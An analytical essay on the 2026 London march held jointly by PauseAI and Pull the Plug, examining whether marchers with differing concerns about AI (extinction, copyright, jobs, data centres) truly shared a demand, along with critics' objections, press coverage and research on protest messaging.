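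Miller's figures give an idea of how much the coalition mattered. He estimates, very roughly, that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled every seven months. He also imagines a million people marching in Westminster after an AI disaster has frightened the public. Without a disaster, growing from 300 people to a million at that rate would take nearly twelve doublings, or about seven years, which is longer than many people in PauseAI think the world has.

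If Miller is right that half of February's marchers came through Pull the Plug, the coalition doubled the turnout, which would otherwise have taken PauseAI about seven months of growth. If the share was three quarters, as another marcher guessed, the coalition quadrupled the turnout, which would have taken about fourteen months. Either gain would justify a few weeks of joint planning, but only if the extra people come back.

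The premise has also weakened since February. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to its own march in November, compared with the roughly 700 expected from Miller's trend.

### The "broad church" before London

The idea of such an alliance went back at least to May 2024, when Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, wanted the movement to be a "broad church" that included artists, writers and copyright owners whose livelihoods AI threatened. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, which excerpts a WIRED article, quotes her as saying that "Pause is the only solution that addresses all of them," so campaigners did not have to decide which harm mattered most. She added that her main motivation was the companies' lack of consent from the public.

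Elmore welcomed people with different motives but expected them to agree on the remedy. Her colleague Felix de Simone similarly described PauseAI US in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in late 2025 as a big tent for people with all sorts of concerns, provided they agreed with the group's proposed solutions. The London coalition was broader still, since Pull the Plug marched without endorsing a pause.

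The phrase "broad church" now has another meaning within PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes use it to call for alliances and language that work across the mainstream political spectrum. They also want PauseAI to avoid any association with general anti-AI feeling, which may be hard at a march where one placard read "Fuck AI".

### How much the agreement proves

Fournes's argument depends on the marchers having reached their conclusion independently, and on their meaning the same thing by it.

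A made-up calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose people are twice as likely to say "slow down" if AI companies are going too fast as they are if the pace is fine. Hearing it from one person should double a listener's odds that the companies are going too fast. Hearing it from six independent people, one for each of the concerns Fournes named, should multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64. If five of them are only repeating the sixth, the odds just double. And if someone invited only people who already wanted AI to slow down, the odds should not change, because those six would have said it whatever the pace.

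The march was close to that last case. PauseAI advertised it to people who wanted a pause, and Pull the Plug to people who thought something was wrong with the way AI was going. An illustrator who enjoys using image generators had no reason to come, nor did a teacher who finds AI a great help with marking. The crowd was therefore evidence that each of these concerns had led some people to want a slowdown, but not of how many people with the same concerns had reached other conclusions.

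Surveys are better for this purpose because they don't sample only people who chose to protest. Real Media cited a representative poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which around nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and public benefit ahead of economic gains, speed and international competition. *UK AI Compass*, a 2026 survey from a little-known publisher, found that 65% thought AI was moving too fast. Fournes could have made a stronger argument from these figures than from the crowd.

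The meaning of such answers is less clear. According to *UK AI Compass*, people want creators paid, children protected and a regulator with real powers, and many are excited about what AI could do for them, so Britain is not a country that "wants to switch AI off". A person can hold all of these opinions and tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without wanting a treaty.

The word "pause" meant different things to people on the march. An Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote, "We were asking for a pause," and compared the mood to a collective intake of breath. The volunteer summed up the message as telling the truth about the technology, acting on safeguards before it is too late and deciding together how to govern it. PauseAI would probably agree with all of this, but its own demand concerns the training of particular models.

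### Four policies that marchers might have meant

The differences are easier to see when "slow down" becomes a specific law or vote. The table lists four policies that some marchers might have welcomed, though they did not vote on any of them.

| Policy | Concerns it would meet | Concerns it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty halting frontier training | Extinction, and job losses caused by more capable future models | Unpaid use of art in existing models, discrimination, and jobs that existing models can already do |
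| A law requiring payment for training data | Unpaid use of creative work | Extinction, autonomous weapons, electricity and water |
| A stop to new data centres in Britain | Further demand for electricity, water and grid connections | Copyright, online harm to children, and frontier training abroad |
| A binding citizens' assembly that votes to let frontier work continue | The public's lack of a say | Extinction, and any present harm on which the assembly does not act |

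Da Rui and Fournes want a global treaty that pauses training of the most capable systems, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. Developers could not build stronger models under such a treaty, but they could presumably keep selling the ones they had. A publisher could still generate its book covers, and the lawyer's employer could still decide it needed fewer lawyers. The leading companies might even become harder to challenge, since nobody could overtake them by training a better model, and people who marched because of corporate power might object to that.

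This also limits Elmore's claim that a pause addresses every harm. If a pause had begun when she made it, in May 2024, the world would have avoided any damage done by the more capable models that followed. But image generators trained on other people's pictures were already on sale, and a pause would not have withdrawn them. A pause can keep better models from making harms worse, which benefits nearly everyone who marched, but it doesn't repair the harm that brought some of them there.

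**Payment for training data** would give the picture-book makers what they are owed, even if it did not protect them from being replaced. It would do nothing about extinction, because a model trained on licensed books is just as capable as one trained on stolen ones. It might slow development a little by making training more expensive, mostly for small developers. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* had warned that a coalition including copyright lobbyists and environmentalists might concentrate on systems that have little to do with existential risk, such as image generators, or back policies that strengthen the largest companies.

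Payment could also change what creators want. An illustrator who receives a fee whenever a developer trains a model on her work earns more if developers train more models. The law would have settled her grievance and removed one of her reasons to come to the next march.

**Stopping new data centres** in Britain alone would relieve the grid and spare local water supplies, but developers could build in other countries and serve British customers from there. If every country stopped building them, frontier developers would run short of computing power, and the result would come close to the pause that PauseAI wants. Miller argues that governments could enforce a pause because so few companies make the chips that AI needs.

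So the environmental and safety campaigners have a possible policy in common, but only on a global scale, while most objections to data centres concern a particular site. PauseAI's leaders are cautious about the connection. Da Rui and Fournes think that parts of the industry want to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs, and they fear that PauseAI would lose credibility if people saw it the same way. Some of PauseAI's supporters would oppose the policy outright. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, which says companies should stop making their models smarter, calls the worry about water "dumb".

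Suppose the government funds a citizens' assembly and promises to follow its decision, and the members vote to let frontier work continue, perhaps with better protection for children. Pull the Plug would have won its central demand, but PauseAI would be worse off than before, because ministers could say that the public had considered a pause and rejected it. Nobody knows how such an assembly would vote, but the enthusiasm that *UK AI Compass* found makes this outcome quite possible.

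A vote to stop would satisfy both groups, but a British assembly could bind only the British government, and through it the laboratories in Britain. Other proposed assemblies have different weaknesses. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* (2026) describes a recommendation for a permanent assembly on AI and society, but ministers could ignore its advice. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Its scope would match the problem's, but some government would still have to enforce its decisions.

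PauseAI says in its press release that it wants the most powerful AI systems to be "safe and democratically controlled". If a democratic body voted to keep developing those systems before anyone knew how to make them safe, PauseAI would have to choose between safety and democratic control. Its plan would let an international safety agency decide when to resume development, whereas Pull the Plug would leave decisions about AI to randomly selected people. This may be the deepest disagreement between the two organisers, but they could march together without resolving it.

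### One demand or several

A government could adopt the treaty, the payment law and the stop to data centres together without contradicting itself, and none of the marchers' concerns required AI to go faster. "Slow down" was therefore a shared demand in the sense that everyone objected to the present direction and wanted somebody other than the companies to have more control over it. The marchers' specific demands differed on what to slow, by what means and on whose authority.

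The marchers probably agreed more about the need for public consent than about how fast AI should be developed. Elmore, Pull the Plug and some of the marchers objected to companies acting without the public's consent. Many people who didn't march feel this way too. According to the University of Edinburgh, the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2025 that 60% of British adults did not think they had a meaningful say in government decisions about AI. But people who want a say in AI development might still support it.

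So Fournes was entitled to ask for a hearing on behalf of everyone present, but it would be a mistake to count them all as supporters of a pause. Da Rui and Fournes later wrote that people who came because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly after the march. This may have happened at some tables, but extinction was only one item in the summary for the whole room.

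The organisers' best reply is that a coalition has to agree on its next step and can settle its final aims later. A picture-book author loses nothing by walking to Google beside someone who fears extinction, as long as neither has to sign the other's petition, and neither did because the sign-up pages were separate. On this view, the policies in the table will become a problem only when the government offers to adopt one of them, and in February it had not begun a consultation.

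The reply is convincing for a march but less so for a movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its many factions share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating, while disagreeing about much else. The London groups, by contrast, agreed on what to do that Saturday but shared only a general goal. Rogers wondered whether safety and ethics campaigners could ever settle on a common goal, and suggested that regular meetings might help. Without a common goal, they have to find something new to agree on each time they act together.

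Agreeing on a written text is one way to do that. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include Pause AI, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a teachers' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders. They presumably disagree about a great deal, but they all signed the same text, which is clearer evidence of agreement than shouting the same slogan.

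Miller has since looked for a next step of this kind in British law. After the march, PauseAI UK began building a coalition of organisations behind an AI liability bill, which would make developers liable for harm their systems cause. He considers it the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass in the short term. Damages could not be collected after human extinction, but having to pay for smaller disasters would give companies a reason to test their models more carefully. A parent worried about chatbots could support the bill without sharing Miller's reasons.

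## Objections from within the march

The organisers' reasons for marching together did not convince everyone, and two marchers published almost opposite complaints about the alliance. One feared extinction and thought that a general dislike of technology companies had overshadowed that danger. The other shared that dislike and thought the speakers had given far too much weight to superhuman AI.

### The marcher who came because of extinction

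*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the AI safety camp, under the username philh. The march was philh's first protest. In the people's assembly, philh sat at the table that split three to three over extinction. Da Rui of PauseAI UK is a friend of philh's and saw the post before it was published.

Philh somewhat reluctantly supported the march's stated purpose. A global pause treaty would probably hurt the economy and need more government oversight than philh liked, but human extinction would be worse. Philh also took deepfakes and job losses seriously, but was otherwise optimistic about AI.

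Most of the speeches were about other things, and philh thought most of them were "frankly dumb". One speaker, probably Rachael Kent, whose subject was corporate power, attacked monopoly power and companies' duties to their shareholders. Philh couldn't see the relevance, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a monopoly on cutting-edge AI or was publicly traded. The complaint is a little unfair, as the march also stopped at Meta and Google, and both Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded.

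Another speaker complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, "as if we're supposed to think nuclear power is a bad thing". A host kept mentioning threats to children, women and young girls. Somebody handed out leaflets against designer babies, which philh favours, but philh did not hold the organisers responsible for the leaflets.

Philh was happy to shout "Pause AI!" but kept quiet during "Pull the plug!", not wanting to promote a group whose speakers philh had found so unimpressive. "Stop the slop!", a chant about low-quality AI content, wasn't philh's concern either. Philh's reaction to "CEOs, back in the basement! Techbros, back in the basement!" was "Fuck you, assholes." Philh gave no argument against the chant, but thought that organisers who wanted people like philh to enjoy protests should know about that reaction. Many people in the safety camp work in technology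 or used to, as Fournes did, so the insult could apply to them as well as to Sam Altman.

The assembly was calmer, but philh mostly stopped listening once extinction became one item on a long list. Philh liked Fournes's speech and walking in a crowd where many people seemed to be against "committing suicide as a species", but philh's overall impression was of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

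### Lending weight

Philh's underlying objection is that a marcher who agrees with only a third of the speeches adds just as much weight to the rest. Journalists report that 300 people marched, not what each of them thinks, and the speeches, chants and headlines determine which message that number is taken to support. Philh described marching as giving the event a "+1", and expected to feel better about it if journalists wrote about extinction and rather sad if they wrote about bad billionaires.

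Good coverage would not remove the whole objection. If superintelligence would kill everyone, even a slightly better chance of stopping it should outweigh a great deal of unwanted support for speeches about monopolies. Philh saw the force of this argument but still didn't like "uncomplicatedly supporting the lesser evil, even if the stakes are high". Philh also thought that groups with deep disagreements should be able to ally where their interests meet, and made fun of sects that condemn each other over tiny differences. But in London, philh had put up with a good deal and didn't feel that the other side was cooperating in return.

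PauseAI had warned people on its sign-up page that the march would bring together groups "with different concerns and perspectives on AI", but the warning did not cover the chants.

A clearer demand might have helped. In *Stop AI march*, the writer Robin Sloan says he joined a 2026 march in San Francisco because it had one clear demand, and that a march against AI in general would not have had the same appeal. At the London march, PauseAI also had a clear demand, for a pause in principle, but Pull the Plug had its own demand and some speeches addressed neither.

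### The replies

The full-time PauseAI volunteer who defended shared protests in the thread, saying they drew more people and weakened the message little, had given up a job in AI research and development to campaign. The volunteer said philh's description of the march seemed about right and disagreed mainly about its audience, which they saw as the general public, journalists, and the politicians who hear from them, rather than LessWrong readers. Most people had barely thought about superintelligence, and the volunteer believed that worrying about losing power over their own lives could lead them to think about it.

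The volunteer didn't say how anyone had measured the harm to the message. There was at least some harm within PauseAI UK, whose members argued at length in their group chat about the word "techbro". A commenter thought the opponents of the word had won. If so, PauseAI could address that complaint before its next march.

One marcher agreed that the speeches were weak but came away happy, trusting Miller's and da Rui's judgement more than before. Another tried to start the chant "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI" at the front. Some people joined in, though philh never heard it, and the marcher considered this small success the only thing that made attending worthwhile.

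Some commenters in the thread debated whether a march could have turned out any other way. One said that protests are a left-wing medium, run by people who know how to protest and don't think like LessWrong's readers. The commenter recalled a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024, where by far the most talented speaker condemned AI companies over Palestine. The speech may not have made sense, the commenter said, but nobody else there could match its passion. Another commenter pointed to the March for Life, an annual American demonstration against abortion that has drawn six-figure crowds for more than twenty years. People on the right can evidently organize marches too, so the safety camp's lack of practice may be a better explanation.

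A vegetarian in the thread argued that the objection was not about party politics, using the example of a campaign against mink farms because they might spread a dangerous flu. If the campaign's protest turned into one against factory farming in general, the vegetarian would expect similar problems, despite agreeing that factory farming is bad, and the public would learn little about flu.

Insisting on a clean message limits turnout. In an earlier online debate about AI protests, one participant pointed out that anyone who will march only with well-informed people who agree with them is in effect choosing small marches.

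Miller had expected reactions like philh's. He made his remark about coalitions in theory and in practice on 4 February in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, a series of short posts, and said he was curious how readers would respond. Philh's response fits the prediction well, including the general remarks in favour of alliances. But philh attended the protest, still felt positive about PauseAI afterwards, and might go to another of its protests, though probably not one held jointly with a group philh disliked. Few people had tested their misgivings before. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major safety organisation had done any coalition-building or activism, and PauseAI was until recently the only exception its author knew of.

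### Would a citizens' assembly decide well?

Some people in the safety camp objected to Pull the Plug's demands as well as its allies. One commenter on LessWrong argued that binding citizens' assemblies on AI "would probably be a disaster", because large parts of the public had been misinformed and unwise about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

Another commenter replied that a citizens' assembly differs from a poll because the organisers pay its members to spend time learning about the issue. As far as the commenter knew, assemblies were pretty good at producing reasonable policy.

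That deals with much of the objection. A person who has never thought about genetically modified crops may give a pollster a bad answer, and a much better one after several weekends of questioning specialists. AI is a harder case because the specialists disagree about the main question. One professor might tell members that extinction is a real possibility and another that it is science fiction, so whoever invited the professors would have a lot of influence over the result. If that result were binding, ministers would have promised to carry it out even if it was bad, whereas they could ignore it if it were only advice.

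Supporters of a pause often cite polls showing that most people want AI to slow down. Distrust of the public is awkward for them, because if people are too ignorant to sit on an assembly, their answers to pollsters can't count for much either.

Philh left the church hall unconvinced that people's assemblies were "the future of intelligent governance". That experience is little evidence about citizens' assemblies, which work differently. A fellow marcher thought it silly to recruit any assembly from protesters, but someone else in the thread defended the exercise, arguing that people remember more of what they have discussed, may make friends who bring them back, and get used to the idea of assemblies.

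### The marcher who came because of the industry

The second critic wrote a short LinkedIn post and then copied it to a blog as *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. The blogger heard "a lot of AI hype" from the speakers and organisers, who warned about artificial general intelligence, praised AI as a transformative technology and suggested it could be great with some moderation. The blogger called this "the worst possible popular front". The term comes from the alliances that left-wing and centrist parties formed against fascism in the 1930s, and it still suggests partners who have put aside serious differences to face a common enemy.

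The blogger sees "AI" as a marketing term for many different technologies, often with bad applications, and as a political construct that keeps very old forms of power in place. The blogger says hardly anyone on the march explained this, and found the talk of doom "often nonsensical" and always remote from the places where people are likely to come across AI. On this view, a speaker who stands outside OpenAI and warns that it may build a superhuman mind is repeating the company's sales pitch and may encourage investors.

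The blogger also thought it "completely futile" to call for regulation and for companies to show their morality by embracing it, arguing that technology companies thrive in an economic system that would not let them behave differently. If that is right, PauseAI's main demand is a waste of time, because it asks chief executives to say something against their companies' interests. PauseAI could answer that agreeing to a pause in principle requires little virtue, since no company would have to stop before its rivals did. Governments can also pass laws without the companies' support, so the blogger's argument works better against appeals to conscience than against regulation.

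Evans recorded the host warming up the crowd at the opening rally by asking whether it could trust "the tech bros" with its data and, seconds later, whether it needed regulation now. These questions could have annoyed both critics.

### The quarrel of 2023

The blogger's complaint is old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Its title compares the models to parrots, which can produce fluent language without understanding it.

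Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticised the letter in a reply on 31 March, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute DAIR, they argued that the harms are "real and present", that people and corporations cause them by deploying automated systems, and that regulators should work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

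PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes more of the reply. The four pointed to exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also attacked the institute's longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. They rejected speed as the main question, writing that the race to build larger models was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They argued that companies had chosen the race for profit and could choose something else.

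That sentence is uncomfortable for the London coalition, because Fournes's "slow down" answers the question of how fast to run.

Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Two months later, AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, which Dylan Baker of DAIR called "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

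The bitterness had causes beyond the letter. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) recounts that some researchers had lost their jobs for raising concerns about algorithmic harm, often at companies that went on to invest heavily in work on the safety camp's problems. People in the safety camp resented being called alarmists or a quasi-religion, and felt that their opponents dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without giving sound reasons. The essay argues that the main underlying disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will naturally see a campaign about it as a distraction, or as advertising.

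### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Bender has not softened her position. In 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book about the industry's hype. *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* summarises their view of doom scenarios as an especially clever kind of hype that recycles an old science-fiction idea about machines with minds of their own.

On 4 May 2026, two months after the London march, Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), to a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. They were dismayed that a politician with a long record on labour rights had mentioned jobs and data centres only in passing. Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, blamed the "enemy of my enemy is my friend" fallacy. She said Sanders knows that the technology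 is awful and the "doomers" are quarrelling with the technology industry's right wing, so they seem like they should be friends. She added that safety campaigners' money for elections, fellowships and think tanks made the mistake easier to make. Her argument is almost the same as the blogger's objection, although none of the three was discussing London.

They also criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons that Tavera had made outside OpenAI's office. Maréchal said everybody understands that people decide what to do with a bomb, whereas talk of a runaway AI moves the blame from its makers to the machine. Bender doubted the analogy with treaties, because governments that limited nuclear weapons were making promises about their own actions, and they would now have to make promises about what private companies do. But governments have made such promises before. Under the Montreal Protocol,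 they agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals that private companies made.

Others on the left have made objections similar to Bender and Hanna's. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* criticizes Sanders for telling the Senate in February that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence.

### Whether a warning is an advertisement

Warnings about existential risk can benefit technology companies and still be true. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* accepts that such warnings help these companies by influencing regulation, attracting staff and encouraging investment, and that well-meaning campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. PauseAI is also an unlikely advertiser for these companies, since it wants to stop them from selling their next models.

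*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of the accusation that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, and that the hype then draws effort away from present harms. The hype and investment might have come without that talk. The second step assumes that one kind of regulation leaves less room for the other, but many people who warn about extinction also want more oversight of today's systems.

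Some critics of the industry are themselves tired of the accusation of hype. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* grants that there is plenty of hype but finds it "dangerously inadequate" to keep calling AI a con or doom talk an advertisement, because that does not explain what is happening. A writer for The Philosophical Salon calls the old claim that language models don't work "simply untenable". That is correct, and it weakens any objection to the alliance that assumes powerful AI is a fantasy. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published the month of the march, adds that disliking AI is different from ignoring it, and that people who ignore it can't do anything about it.

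The London blogger's complaint was about who benefits from the speeches, and the blogger didn't claim that the technology fails to work. The complaint would still apply if AI became extremely capable, and might be stronger, since the companies would then have more power to misuse.

### Each thought the other had set the tone

Philh and the blogger walked the same route past the same speakers. Philh heard a protest against big technology companies with a few references to extinction, while the blogger heard a lot of doom from people who took the companies' claims at face value. The march was probably a mixture of the two, and each critic remembered the parts they disliked. Psychologists have found that partisans on opposite sides can similarly each see the same news report as biased against them.

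These are two people's impressions, and neither person represents a whole camp. People who enjoy a march are also less likely to write a long post about it. The volunteer who described the day for Extinction Rebellion UK noticed neither hype nor hostility, and wrote that the placards "weren't anti-technology", though Philh had seen one that said "Fuck AI".

If the two accounts are roughly accurate, the organisers could not have satisfied both critics by changing the balance of topics, because another speech about extinction would have pleased philh but annoyed the blogger. Miller's separate sign-up page didn't help much either, since everyone there heard the same speeches.

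Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call this sort of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence". Each camp states its priorities in a shared venue and avoids the difficult questions about how those priorities conflict. This allows a broad coalition and a united front but leaves the disagreements unresolved. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", in which the camps set out their disagreements openly and work together on problems they share. Both approaches are rare, at least among researchers. Of the more than 3,500 papers from the two fields that an AI model graded for the study, 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field. Of the rest, 72 fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation.

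According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, some people in the ethics camp mainly want the other side to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. PauseAI could easily have made this small concession in a speech outside OpenAI, but no account of the day mentions anyone doing so.

Both critics blamed the speakers more than the crowd. The blogger thought the speakers didn't necessarily represent the marchers, and saw potential in so many strands coming together. Both also wanted the speeches to be more specific. Philh explained that the problem with "generic lefty anti-big-tech" was mostly the word "generic", and would have minded the attack on shareholders much less if the speaker had said why it was bad for AI companies to go public. The blogger wanted to hear what AI is and where people encounter it. An illustrator describing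 how her pictures ended up in a particular image generator might have interested both, although philh also wanted someone to mention extinction.

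## What observers and research say about the mix of motives

Philh and the blogger each judged the march by what they had hoped to hear. Reporters came with fewer expectations, and some commented on the odd mix of people. Researchers have run experiments on what makes a protest persuasive. None studied this march, but several of their results are relevant to it.

### The reporters' verdicts

Transformer described the mixture as both a challenge and an opportunity. Its reporter concluded that influencing AI, let alone stopping it, would take a mass movement, which would have to be a "broad church" that included both people who fear the end of art and people who fear the end of humanity. The organisers' next test, in the reporter's view, would be to hold that coalition together and expand it.

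The march offered some evidence that a broad appeal works. The crowd was several times larger than at PauseAI's protest the summer before, and many newcomers joined the academics, technologists and policy people who usually worry about extinction. The reporter took the marchers' ignorance of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as good news for the organisers, because it meant the invitation had reached people who don't follow AI companies. A movement that wants to grow needs such people, since most of those who follow the companies have already heard of PauseAI.

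The same reporter saw why the coalition might be hard to hold together. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, Kent spoke about Apple, and the marchers kept bringing up data centres and water, which appear in neither PauseAI's demand nor Pull the Plug's. Transformer also noted that climate and economic campaigners had demanded citizens' assemblies before and had "rarely made much headway". It didn't think this would necessarily stop the groups from building public pressure, which suggests it rated the alliance more highly than the policies.

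Observers disagree about whether the safety camp needs a mass movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the camp to get what it wants. In 2025, Leicht had argued against building such a movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Campaigners hoped to make many voters care about AI safety and then organise them to press politicians, but Leicht thought the campaigners were "summoning spirits" that they could not control. The London march gave some support to both views, since it attracted newcomers but also someone who handed out leaflets against designer babies.

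MIT Technology Review suggested that the range of demands might explain the march's lack of urgency. This is plausible, since several demands are harder to press urgently than one, but a march with a single demand might have been just as unhurried. The marchers were addressing closed offices on a Saturday, at an event that PauseAI had advertised as suitable for families. PauseAI UK also deliberately adopts "a more measured tone than a typical advocacy group" to suit its relatively moderate members, Miller writes in *One year of PauseAI UK*.

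Evans barely noticed a mix of motives. His *Spectator* column, published seven weeks after the march, describes a "stop-the-bots demonstration" without naming any of the groups behind it. When the host taught the crowd to chant "It's not too late to regulate", he joked that she had turned the marchers into robots. When they booed fossil fuels and nuclear power, he compared them to cavemen howling at an eclipse.

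Evans's serious argument was about jobs. In the 1970s, he recalled, experts predicted that the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999, but new technology created more work than it destroyed. That is a reasonable reply to someone who fears unemployment, if AI turns out to resemble earlier machines. It doesn't address the illustrators' complaint about copyright or the fear of extinction, although Evans had heard marchers chanting that if companies "build Big AI, every one of us will die". He made a stronger point when he complained that a speaker had called for binding regulations without explaining how anyone would enforce them.

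### What the press thought the march was about

Philh had hoped to read about extinction in the coverage and dreaded articles about bad technology billionaires. The organisers had offered journalists a version of each story. PauseAI opened its press release by demanding that chief executives support a pause, then cited Russell's comparison of the odds of extinction to Russian roulette. Pull the Plug wrote on its sign-up page that unchecked technology was stripping lives of creativity, security and connection, "all because of a few tech companies".

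The table compares five published accounts. One is only a photographer's caption, from Sangiuliano's *‘March Against The Machines’ in London, UK*, but picture editors rely on captions to know what they are buying.

| Account | What it leads with | What it reports about a pause | Citizens' assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The variety of motives in one crowd | PauseAI wants a pause in frontier development | Yes |
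| Real Media | The American military's plans for AI | Hassabis supports a pause in principle | Yes |
| MLex | The joint call for safe, democratically controlled AI | Campaigners want a global pause on frontier research | Yes |
| Evans | Automation and robots | Nothing | No |
| Sangiuliano | The expansion of data centres | Nothing | No |

Neither of philh's stories dominated the five accounts. None led with extinction. Real Media came closest to the story about billionaires, with a passage on "super-rich tech oligarchs", but it began with the Pentagon. It didn't mention extinction, even when it introduced Fournes, the head of PauseAI. It reported instead that Fournes wants the public to see working in AI as antisocial.

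Transformer, Real Media, Evans and Sangiuliano all left out PauseAI's main demand, which was that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say they would support a conditional pause. Citizens' assemblies got more coverage, perhaps because the marchers held something similar afterwards.

Each account also has a different lead, as one would expect if reporters could choose among half a dozen speeches. Sangiuliano's caption may instead describe all of that weekend's protests together, since campaigners were demonstrating against data centres around the country. Either way, a newspaper that bought the picture could have presented a march past OpenAI as a protest about electricity.

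Five accounts are far too few to show how the press covered the march. One is a humorous column, another is by an outlet that sympathised with the marchers, and none is from a large newspaper, though Miller lists the Independent and the *Wall Street Journal* among those that reported on the day. Philh, who had seen two other articles by the time of writing, found SW Londoner surprisingly positive and MIT Technology Review mixed. There was also no single-issue march that weekend for comparison. Journalists might have written about robots and oligarchs whatever the speakers said, and they also had an American attack on Iran to report.

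### Which dangers alarm people, and which move them to act

Social Change Lab, where Rogers works, has done the most relevant British research on public reactions. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) described civil society's response to AI as small and divided between people addressing present harms and people addressing extinction. The lab then used a page on the fundraising site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to ask donors to fund a study of what it called the "mobilization gap". Polls find that most people are concerned about AI, but very few do anything about it. The lab would show people messages about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction, then measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

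The lab ran a trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It randomly assigned them messages and registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. A technology founder new to AI safety summarises the results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38, while extinction came last with 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening or that affected someone they felt responsible for. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

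The top harm in the index scores exactly 100, so the lab presumably measured the others relative to it. Extinction's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on it, or that environmental campaigners would draw seven times as many protesters as PauseAI.

Transformer had seen another result from the lab, in which autonomous weapons were more likely than any other issue to make people see AI as threatening. This is compatible with the environment coming first on the index, because the danger that frightens people most may not be the one they act on. People can object to a proposed data centre's planning application or write to their local councillor, but they may not know whom to contact about autonomous weapons.

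Autonomous weapons don't stand out in every survey, however. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a think tank's poll from the week of the march, found 54% of American adults very concerned about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. The figure was also 54% for AI that secretly tracks people's online activity, and 56% for AI that spreads misinformation. ITIF asked how concerned people were about each possibility, not whether it made AI seem threatening, and Britons may differ from Americans. Autonomous weapons were a good subject for Tavera's speech outside OpenAI, but several others might have worked equally well.

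Extinction also came last in an earlier test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Jobs did much worse in the British trial, so the finding that extinction ranks last is more reliable than the order of the other harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for this result. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they struggle to imagine exponential change, and a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue. These reasons can't be the whole explanation, because fear of nuclear war, which might also have killed nearly everyone, brought hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets of London in the early 1980s. But those protesters already believed the bomb was real, whereas many people regard superintelligence as science fiction.

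These tests seem to favour a mixed march. PauseAI's subject moves the fewest people, so the group has a lot to gain from marching with people who care about water or work. But the researchers only compared the harms, and nobody tested an invitation to a march about all of them. Someone angry about a local reservoir might well sign a petition but stay at home if they learned that half the speeches would be about superintelligence.

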